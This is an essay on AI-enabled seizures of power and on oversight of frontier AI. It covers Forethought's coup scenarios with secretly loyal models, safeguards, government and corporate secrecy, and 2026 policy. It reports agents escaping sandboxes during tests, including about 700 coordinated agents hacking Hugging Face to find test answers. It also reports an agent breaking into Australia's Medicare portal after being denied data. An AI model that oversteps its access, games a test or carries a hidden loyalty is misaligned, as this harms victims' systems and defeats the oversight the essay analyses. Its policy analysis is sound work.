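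The head of a government-owned laboratory could also try to seize power. In a Forethought scenario, the US government puts a director, Nathan Reeves, in charge of all frontier research in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a secret loyalty to him into every later model. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with combat robots. A treacherous chief executive of a private company might do the same, but Reeves has no competitor able to examine his models.

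A chief executive has exclusive access from the start, and Davidson thinks the heads of AI companies face few effective checks. But a company can't openly tell the army that its robots will obey the chief executive. It would have to build in a secret loyalty that could survive tests by employees, customers and the military. If anyone kept a copy of the model, a better test could expose the plot five years later. The armed forces would probably also use hundreds of specialised systems, and building hidden control into all of them might be very hard.

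A chief executive might instead build his own army. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its research and then its factories, and when the government tries to break it up, it makes thousands of tiny drones. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He thinks this is because weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the state, and because armies buy from many companies. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a company with much better AI than its competitors might become the army's only real supplier.

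History gives more reason to worry about presidents than about company executives. Elected leaders have dismantled democracies from within, whereas the few corporate coups have mostly involved rich American firms in poor countries, such as the fruit companies in Central America. This record is a weak guide because no company in it had anything like superintelligence, but most of the other evidence consists of thought experiments.

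The head of an independent team would have neither a president's authority nor a company's customers. No army would agree to obey such a person openly, and models secretly loyal to that person would reach the armed forces only if the government or a company adopted them. A laboratory with a few dozen people and a fraction of a company's chips probably wouldn't have exclusive access to the most advanced models, but a single international laboratory that did all frontier research would. Its independence could then be a drawback, because a rule that stops ministers from dismissing the director over an inconvenient publication also makes it harder to dismiss a director they suspect of plotting to seize power.

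The outside checks that remain differ in each case.

| Who might seize power | Check on open loyalty | Check on secret loyalty | Check on exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| President with the only frontier project | Courts, Congress and any human soldiers who can still refuse | Very little, since no outsider has comparable AI to test with | Congress or allies, if they can use the same systems |
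| Chief executive of one company among several | The government, as customer and regulator | Competitors and the military's testers | Competitors, and a government that can close the company |
| Head of an independent team working alongside companies | The team's funders and the government | Anyone who tests the team's models before adopting them | Companies with equally good or better models |

### One project or several

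In the table, much of the danger from the president comes from having only one project, which isn't the same as government ownership. Forethought's earlier research note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), looks at what would change if the United States and its allies had one project instead of several.

A single government project would replace the competing companies, removing most of the outsiders who have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. A company, for example, would gain from showing that a competitor's model secretly favoured its maker. The single project would also have more staff, chips and money than any one company has now.

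The public would probably get less access to advanced AI under a single project. Companies sell good models early and cheaply because a competitor will if they don't. A single project could keep its best models to itself without losing customers to a competitor. The people inside the project would then be able to do far more than anyone outside it, which would affect the balance of political power.

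The project and the government would also become more closely tied. The president has limited time, so he could work more closely with one laboratory than with each of several. The project would gain the state's other resources, and the project and the government would each become less able to check the other.

Forethought's later report on coups adds that outsiders could not properly test a single project's models, because the project would know much more than anyone else about how to create and detect secret loyalties. The project would probably test its models using AI systems that might have the same secret loyalty. If the armed forces bought everything from the project, one hidden flaw could affect all their machines.

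In its 2024 note, Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though it calls this guess "very uncertain". It holds more firmly that nobody should be very confident that centralisation would be good. The guess depends partly on judgements about racing and information security, and on how likely people are to lose control of AI altogether. Forethought puts that likelihood below 10%, lower than many other people do. Someone who thought it much higher could accept Forethought's account of power and still want a single project, if it would be more cautious. A government project would also make less difference if power became concentrated in one or two companies anyway, which might happen. Forethought thinks the gap between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the gap between the two arrangements.

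A private monopoly would have most of the same faults, since it would have no competitors and little reason to share its best models. A government could own two laboratories and make each inspect the other's work. That would help against a treacherous director, but the president would control both laboratories and could order them to make their systems obey him. Having several laboratories mainly protects against secret loyalty, and private ownership gives some protection against a president, so a single government project would have neither protection.

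A single developer could also emerge without the government's help. Forethought expects rising costs to leave fewer developers, though not necessarily just one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it, two companies can split the market and both cover their costs. The greater danger is that whoever automates AI research first pulls far ahead. Forethought suggests making the leader sell its competitors the weights of models that used a tenth as much effective compute as its best one, which would limit its lead. (Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computing power.)

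### Company boards and political power

Supporters of the democratic case can answer some of this well by pointing out that nobody designed company boards to hold political power. The public can't vote a board out, and when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, it had to reinstate him within a week.

Davidson partly agrees. He told AXRP that present arrangements do very little to constrain the companies, or to stop a president from demanding unrestricted models from them. These safeguards are so weak that a government project carefully designed to prevent coups could probably reduce the risk. But he thinks that several projects under strict rules on safety and transparency would reduce it further. Supporters of a government project therefore have to show that a well-designed one would be safer than today's lightly regulated companies, and also explain why the government couldn't regulate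 the companies well instead.

Accountability to voters is also a weaker safeguard here than usual. Being elected gives a president a legitimate claim to obedience, which makes open loyalty easier to get. Voters could remove him only at the next election, perhaps after years of very fast AI progress, and only if that election was fair.

A company has a government above it, as Forethought points out in *AGI and World Government*, whereas a government that runs the project itself has to rely on its own courts and legislature to restrain its president. This argument is strong as long as the government is more powerful than the company and knows what the company is doing. It is much weaker if the army depends on the company's models, or if officials can't tell what the company has built. Forethought therefore wants developers to disclose the abilities of the models they use only internally, and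 wants governments to hire enough technical staff to understand them.

A company is less able to restrain a president. It can refuse a request, which is its half of Bostrom's dual veto, but Davidson expects a few companies to have little bargaining power if a president demanded models without safeguards. They would still be harder to control than a laboratory whose director the president could dismiss.

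These arguments suggest that replacing several well-regulated companies with one government project would raise the risk of a coup. If the alternative were one dominant, unregulated company, the choice would be much closer.

### Safeguards inside a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, supposes that the US government has already put all AGI development under its direct control, and asks how to make that safer. She takes no position on whether the government should do this. She focuses on accidents and misuse and leaves the general problem of concentrated power to others, but some of her safeguards would also hinder someone trying to seize power.

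An internal audit team would check whether the project followed its safety rules and whether the rules worked. It could come under a special inspector general, like the ones the government set up for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank bailout. Inspectors general can demand records and hear from whistleblowers. A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage of a model's development, so that the estimate would not come from the people who wanted to go ahead.

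A civilian board of technical experts would then make the decision. Congress would give the board legal power to block large new training runs and certain internal uses of a model. The most important decisions, such as whether to start using a newly trained model inside the project, would need more than a simple majority.

These bodies could make it difficult for a director like Reeves to build a secret loyalty into a model. He would have to change code or training data that auditors could inspect, and then get the model past a board he hadn't appointed. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff briefly halt a training run, but that only helps while the project still has staff. Forethought wants different human teams to control different stages of development even after AI could do all the work, because a director who has replaced everyone has no staff left to witness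 what he does.

The same bodies would do much less to stop a president from seizing power. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe, and Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the board, as far as possible, out of decisions about how the government used AI. A model that reliably obeyed the president and nobody else might pass every safety test, and its reliability would make it more useful in a coup.

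A president could also try to dismiss the people who stood in his way. Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law, but refused to reinstate those who had sued. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing the board much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is chosen, where the president nominates the five members and the Senate confirms them. Trump dismissed one of those commissioners in June 2025.

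Her plan for responding to an "internal coup" has a similar gap. She says that stopping one may require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. This could work against conspirators inside the laboratory if the army didn't depend on their software. But if the president were the conspirator, he would be the one with authority to send the troops.

In 2024 Forethought asked what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and said it had seen no plan that came close to being robust enough. In a later report, it accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but gives reasons to have them anyway. Safeguards might deter many people who would take power if it were easy. Even powerful people have an interest in making a seizure of power difficult before anyone knows who will be in a position to attempt it. And a leader can't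 remove every safeguard alone. Forethought's examples include a supplier's terms of service, which a government that buys AI can't rewrite by itself. A government that owned the laboratory, however, would set those terms itself.

### Safeguards that depend on outsiders

The armed forces could buy AI from several suppliers. Davidson told AXRP that even two would bring much of the benefit, because each could examine the other's models for secret loyalties. For example, an OpenAI system might control a robot that an Anthropic system could shut down. The two systems would need to be separate all the way back to the original models. If ten weapons companies used the same AI to design their products, one secret loyalty could spread to all ten.

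Congress could pass a law requiring several suppliers and refuse to fund anything else. A president might ignore the law, but replacing thousands of machines that already had a competitor's off switch would take time, and people would notice. Having several suppliers would not help if the president openly ordered all of them to make their systems obey him. Forethought proposes dividing command to guard against this. Lower-ranking officers could each control a small group of weapons, or large operations could require approval from several officials, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. This would restore some of the protection that comes from needing human soldiers, as long as the president couldn't quickly replace the officers.

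Developers could also train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Whoever controls the training could later remove this, so Forethought suggests recording a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short code that changes if anybody alters them. Several outside bodies that kept copies of the fingerprint and regularly checked the systems could detect tampering, though they would still need the power to do something about it. Leaders who dismantle democracies often change the law as they go, and an AI system that followed every new law would help them. The United States itself began with an illegal rebellion, and Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, raised the opposite worry that law-abiding AI systems could make a country too stable.

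Sharing access is a more direct answer to exclusive access. Forethought would decide who gets access based on the ability. Help with strategy and general intellectual work should normally be public. Hacking tools should go first to the people who protect critical systems, and several government bodies should oversee weapons design. Auditors need strong AI research tools of their own to find a sophisticated secret loyalty. Forethought considers access by a single person the worst arrangement. Letting nobody use a dangerous ability is safe only if nobody can break the restrictions, because anyone who did would have sole access to it.

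Competing companies share their models because they need customers, while a single project would share them only if a rule required it. Members of Congress from both parties who used the project's systems every day would notice at once if somebody cut them off. They might not notice if the project kept giving them last year's model, so they would need auditors who could see what the project was running internally. Forethought also suggests a much smaller project that would do only the pre-training and safety tests, and would have to give several companies access to models close to its best. The companies would adapt and sell these models, so they and their customers would have a strong interest in keeping the supply open. The project would still have the newest model first.

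Another option is to divide control among several governments. Forethought wants any centralised project to have oversight from more than one branch of government and ideally from allied countries, and cites the joint committee that Britain, Canada and the United States set up under the Quebec Agreement. An American president couldn't dismiss a British or Japanese official but could ignore one, especially if all the data centres were in the United States. Forethought also suggests supporting frontier development and chip production in several countries, which would be harder to undo. An ally with its own data centres and an equally good model could still defend itself after a coup, rather than only object to it from a committee.

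## Secrecy and accountability in companies and in government

Most safeguards against a seizure of power depend on outsiders knowing what happens inside the laboratory. Congress can't cut funding for a project it has never heard of, and an army can't reject a model for faults the developer has hidden. Different laws protect company and government secrets, and outsiders have different ways of uncovering each.

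### Government secrets

Classification is the strongest legal form of secrecy a US agency can use. Officials mark information confidential, secret or top secret according to how much they think its release would damage national security, and anyone who leaks it can go to prison. Reality Winner, a National Security Agency contractor, was sentenced to more than five years in 2018 for sending a news site one report on Russian hacking. President Obama's 2009 order on classification barred officials from using it to hide crimes or mistakes or to prevent embarrassment. That rule is hard to enforce, because anyone who wants to check the files needs a clearance and then can't tell the public what is in them.

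Secrecy also limits oversight by Congress. Its committees can summon officials, demand documents and cut budgets, but they usually oversee secret programmes behind closed doors. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. The director said no, "not wittingly". Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew the answer was wrong, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so. The public found out three months later, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the collection of phone records.

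Inspectors general can read secret files and interview staff without waiting for a leak, and they report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency. The defence secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, but must tell Congress why. A president can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did in January 2025.

Anyone may ask a federal agency for records under the Freedom of Information Act, and sue if it refuses. The act has nine exemptions, and a report on a frontier model might fall under several of them. The agency could withhold test results as classified, details of the model as the developer's confidential business information, and a disagreement among the testers as internal advice. The act doesn't cover Congress, the courts or the president's closest advisers.

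A lawsuit is less useful against a government than against a company, because the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. The Supreme Court established the modern rule in 1953, in a case about a bomber that had crashed while testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The air force refused, and the court accepted its reasons without reading the report. In 2000 a daughter of one of the victims found a declassified copy, which described the aircraft's poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment.

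### Company secrets

A company can keep nearly anything secret without asking an official. Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as the company takes reasonable steps to guard it. This protection is weaker than classification in some ways. A competitor that discovers the same idea independently may use it. Since 2016, federal law has also protected employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected crime, though not those who take the secret to a newspaper.

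Companies can also silence employees by contract. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares that were often worth more than everything else they owned. It dropped the practice within days of a Vox article about it. California's 2025 AI law now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but many dangerous or embarrassing things are not serious enough to qualify.

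Securities law gives outsiders only limited information about security incidents at AI companies. A company on the US stock market must report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately owned in the summer of 2026, so the rule didn't apply to them. Even for a listed company, the rule mainly covers damage to its own systems and data, so if one company's AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim is more likely to have to report it.

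The California law is closer to what is needed, because it requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But most categories of incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The category that best fits a break-in that hurt nobody requires that a model deceive its developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could dispute almost every part of that definition. The public also can't get individual reports through the state's open-records law, and will have to rely on yearly anonymised summaries, beginning in 2027.

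Lawsuits have been more revealing. In Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever testified under oath that he had written a 52-page memo for the board criticising Sam Altman, whom the board later dismissed. OpenAI is unlikely to have published this voluntarily. But discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, happens only if somebody has grounds to sue, and it can take years.

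### The break-ins of 2026

During tests in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside computer systems without permission. It took time for anyone outside the companies to find out.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | After 16 July, and by about 19 July | About 20 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's part in it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
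| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic and three organisations | During tests going back to April | By 30 July | Not established | 30 July | Anthropic |

OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to keep them off it, and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, because they had inferred that it might have the answers to the test.

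Hugging Face noticed the attack, stopped it and told the public on 16 July, without knowing whose agent was responsible. In *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai cite people familiar with the investigation who say that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after reading about the attack, and found clues in its own logs that weekend. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, but doesn't say when. Both versions could be true if the team searched the logs after reading Hugging Face's announcement. A spokeswoman told Reuters that its story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't respond when asked to describe them.

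OpenAI quickly disclosed its role, within a day or so of contacting the victim, but took longer to give details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged questions about the attack at a press event on 23 July, and that five days later Hugging Face published a 23-page report while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published a letter in which the Republican chairman of a cybersecurity subcommittee and its senior Democrat asked Altman for a briefing. They were especially concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened.

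OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups, study the agents' behaviour. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's posts in July had described "a combination of OpenAI models" without indicating these numbers.

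The Medicare case took much longer to emerge because the victim hadn't noticed the break-in. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The company says it learned of this in August, during a review prompted partly by the Hugging Face case, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. If Hugging Face had been worse at spotting intruders, the Medicare break-in might still be unknown.

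OpenAI then waited about four weeks before telling the Australian government, and emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare found the message almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in New York on 23 September. He said investigators didn't believe the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also told Altman that the company had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

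Fourteen weeks passed between the Medicare break-in and Albanese's announcement. For the first eight weeks, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It was running so many tests that its later review covered billions of agent runs. Better monitoring might have helped during this period, but a duty to report incidents within 15 days wouldn't have, because OpenAI hadn't yet found the incident. The next four weeks are harder to excuse because OpenAI's security team had already recorded it. A legal deadline would have helped most at this stage. The Australian government was partly at fault for the last two weeks.

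The public knows about the Australian government's own delay because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents. In November, the minister responsible gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Some showed officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. OpenAI's internal messages from the same weeks remain private, so outsiders can reconstruct the government's response much better than the company's.

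Anthropic discovered its own cases and published them. According to a July report by Anadolu Agency, a Turkish news service, the company said that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. One model released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The earliest test took place in April, three to four months before the announcement. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the incidents voluntarily, but because disclosure is voluntary, the table includes only break-ins that somebody detected and chose to reveal.

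No comparable record exists for a state laboratory, because no government is known to run a frontier one. The lack of a record doesn't show that a state laboratory would have fewer accidents or report them faster. If a secret American laboratory had been running the same hacking test, Hugging Face would still have noticed the attack and told the public, but it might never have learned who was behind it. The laboratory would have had a strong reason to keep quiet, since admitting responsibility would have revealed what its models could do. In the Medicare case, it would also have had to admit to breaking into an ally's computers.

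Something similar has happened with ordinary hacking tools. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and had told Microsoft about the flaw only after someone stole the NSA's tool for exploiting it. That May, attackers used the stolen tool in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. The NSA kept the flaw secret on purpose, so this isn't quite the same as an accident, but it shows why an agency that values a capability may be slow to warn the people it endangers.

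### Atomic secrecy

The closest precedent for a state monopoly on a dangerous technology is American nuclear research after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the laboratories and materials of the army's Manhattan Project to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material to generate power, unless the commission judged it safe to publish. Such information is often called "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. Under a similar law for AI, a new training method could become secret as soon as a student thought of it.

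The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed the death penalty for anyone who passed on restricted data intending to harm the United States. It also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, even though the wartime Quebec Agreement had promised such cooperation. That agreement had been kept secret from the lawmakers, including the act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon.

Congress did try to supervise the new commission. The act set up a committee of senators and representatives and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". On paper, this is about as much oversight as anyone has proposed for a government AI project.

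The human radiation experiments show how much could still be hidden. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then for the Atomic Energy Commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body handles it, apparently without telling most of them what it was. In April 1947 a commission official, Colonel O. G. Haywood, ordered staff not to release any document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He told them to mark such documents secret, but didn't claim that releasing them would help the Soviet Union build a bomb.

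The full story took almost 50 years to come out. The commission investigated the injections in 1974, and a congressional subcommittee reported on them in 1986, but few people paid attention until the *Albuquerque Tribune* identified some of the patients in 1993. President Clinton then appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which had access to the classified files. Its *Final Report* (1995) covers several thousand experiments that the government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracers that were unlikely to harm anyone. But the committee concluded that officials had kept some information secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

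Companies have also hidden dangers for decades. Tobacco companies knew much more about smoking and cancer than they admitted, and the public learned how much when American states sued them in the 1990s and obtained millions of pages of internal documents. People who lived downwind of the government's nuclear tests had less success in court. In 1984 a federal judge found that the government had negligently failed to warn them about fallout, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because the law protects the government from lawsuits over many policy choices. Congress eventually passed a separate law to compensate them.

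The plutonium injections predated the Freedom of Information Act, the modern inspectors general and today's rules on medical consent. A government AI laboratory would face more checks than the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1947. But most of those checks become much weaker once the work is classified, and Haywood's order shows that officials may classify information for reasons other than keeping it from an enemy.

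### What happened to CAISI

CAISI is a more recent case of a government agency sharing less with the public. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it. As a civilian body, it could publish some of its test results.

Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in April 2026 the White House asked the AI-testing centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, NIST, became the centre's acting director as well.

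In May the centre announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company, and White House officials told it to take the announcement down. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put a new executive order into effect. Testing continued in private. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports.

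By October the centre had been renamed CAISSI, and the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The centre still had no permanent director and still wasn't publishing its research.

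Critics of the arrangement told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about hacking and biological weapons, and might alter or play down findings that the AI industry disliked. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But when a centre doesn't publish, outsiders have no earlier version to compare with the official one and would have trouble detecting a change.

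Other people think that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. It could use the money, since its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. A tester the president listens to might well achieve more than one whose reports nobody in power reads. So far, though, the loss of publication is certain, with no assurance of extra money.

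The centre was never fully independent. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that it relied on voluntary agreements with developers and described itself as the industry's main contact in government. She would prefer a network of university and non-profit institutes with their own computers and steady funding, which would publish their methods and results. OpenAI wanted the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. Companies may prefer a civilian tester they know to an intelligence agency that could delay their products.

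The government has good reasons to keep some test results secret. A public ranking of which models are best at breaking into banks would be useful to criminals, and a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass. But the government could publish its overall conclusions, and how confident it was in them, without publishing the questions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already tells car buyers how each car model did in its crash tests.

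### The order and the accord

President Trump signed the executive order on frontier AI in June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in May he had cancelled the signing of a nearly identical draft after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, requires several agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.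 The government must protect the developers' confidential information. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence.

This gives officials more information but the public hardly any. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could miss important models if developers decline to take part, the government's definition is too narrow or the review is too short. It adds that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

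The review is also tied to a planned release, so it can miss models that developers keep for internal use. OpenAI says the more capable of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. A developer could have fully complied with the June order without ever showing such a model to the government.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business, signed the White House accord in September. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their AI systems behaved as intended, and to try to stop the systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

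The accord had no public timetable until officials met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce controls against unexpected access to other systems.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying with the accord.

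These steps address some of the failures behind the break-ins. An auditor with access to OpenAI's logs might have noticed the Medicare case before August, and could have asked why nobody had told Australia. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and none of the published milestones requires anyone to make the auditor's findings public. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that missed the January deadline would be embarrassed but not fined.

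### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September and committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its models and records. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could see models that the company never releases, which the June order might not cover. They could also learn about an accident while the company was still investigating it.

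METR's work on the Hugging Face attack shows how useful outside evaluation can be, but also its limits, since OpenAI decided to invite the researchers in after the attack had become front-page news. The Associated Press points out that the companies can restrict evaluators' access or stop using them altogether. Hatheway notes that METR publishes its findings but also receives computing credits from companies whose models it tests.

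Bank supervision offers a better model. US regulators keep examiners permanently at the largest banks, and a bank can't remove them for asking unwelcome questions. Congress could give evaluators embedded in AI companies the same protection and require them to report serious incidents to a public body. Without such a law, evaluators depend on the company's goodwill and may have to choose between speaking up and keeping their access.

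### The Super Intelligence Force and the scientists' letter

Trump announced his Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that the force has no legal powers of its own. It therefore can't order a company to open its files. The Freedom of Information Act may not apply to the force, since its main job is to coordinate and advise.

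The force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about AI. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science council to study risks to critical infrastructure, the risks of biological weapons, and the control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Sacks, who had warned that overzealous testing could slow the industry, sits on that council.

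Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and a Pentagon official treats AI safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The trade commission's chairman is a partial exception, because consumer protection is his agency's main job. But all of the force's leaders work for the president, and nobody outside the administration can require them to publish what they learn.

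More than 400 scientists from 34 countries want an independent body, rather than the companies or the White House, to oversee frontier AI. In an open letter in October, the signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that the companies' voluntary promises were not enough. The body would set industry-wide rules for containing AI models and keep a public register of serious incidents, the Hungarian news site Infostart reported. Developers would at first have to keep the most advanced models cut off from outside networks and under independent supervision.

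Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, refused to sign. He thinks the recent incidents mostly show engineering mistakes and are weak evidence of a threat to humanity's existence. He may be right about the cause, but a public register would help with engineering mistakes too. Airlines and regulators share reports of ordinary equipment failures so that other crews don't encounter the same fault in flight.

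The register would have to cover government laboratories to be useful for comparing them with companies. A state could agree to report every accident to an independent body and still classify the most important ones. An inspector with a clearance could at least check that the secret entries existed, count them and publish the total. For decades, the public had less information than that about the plutonium injections.

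## Can a private developer refuse military uses?

The case for giving a private company a veto over government AI assumes that the company can refuse its government and survive. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans, or for weapons that choose and kill their targets without human involvement. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded by trying to cut the company off from the whole federal government and from every defence contractor. Anthropic sued, and the court records contain much of the two sides' private correspondence.

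### The terms in dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By then the department was using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with a looser usage policy than the public one. That policy allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

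These two restrictions were only promises in a contract. After supplying a model, Anthropic couldn't read the department's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. If an officer had used Claude to search millions of Americans' private records, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The department insisted on a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, not just Anthropic's.

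Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the point by email for three months with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Michael's objections were partly practical. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. That would be absurd in the middle of a battle. But the call was for exceptions to the two rules, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in military decisions. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, but Amodei had already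 told the department that the company did not object to it.

### From an ultimatum to a ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

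Amodei (2026) publicly refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. A government could believe both if it needed the product but distrusted the supplier, though it would then be strange to give up the product.

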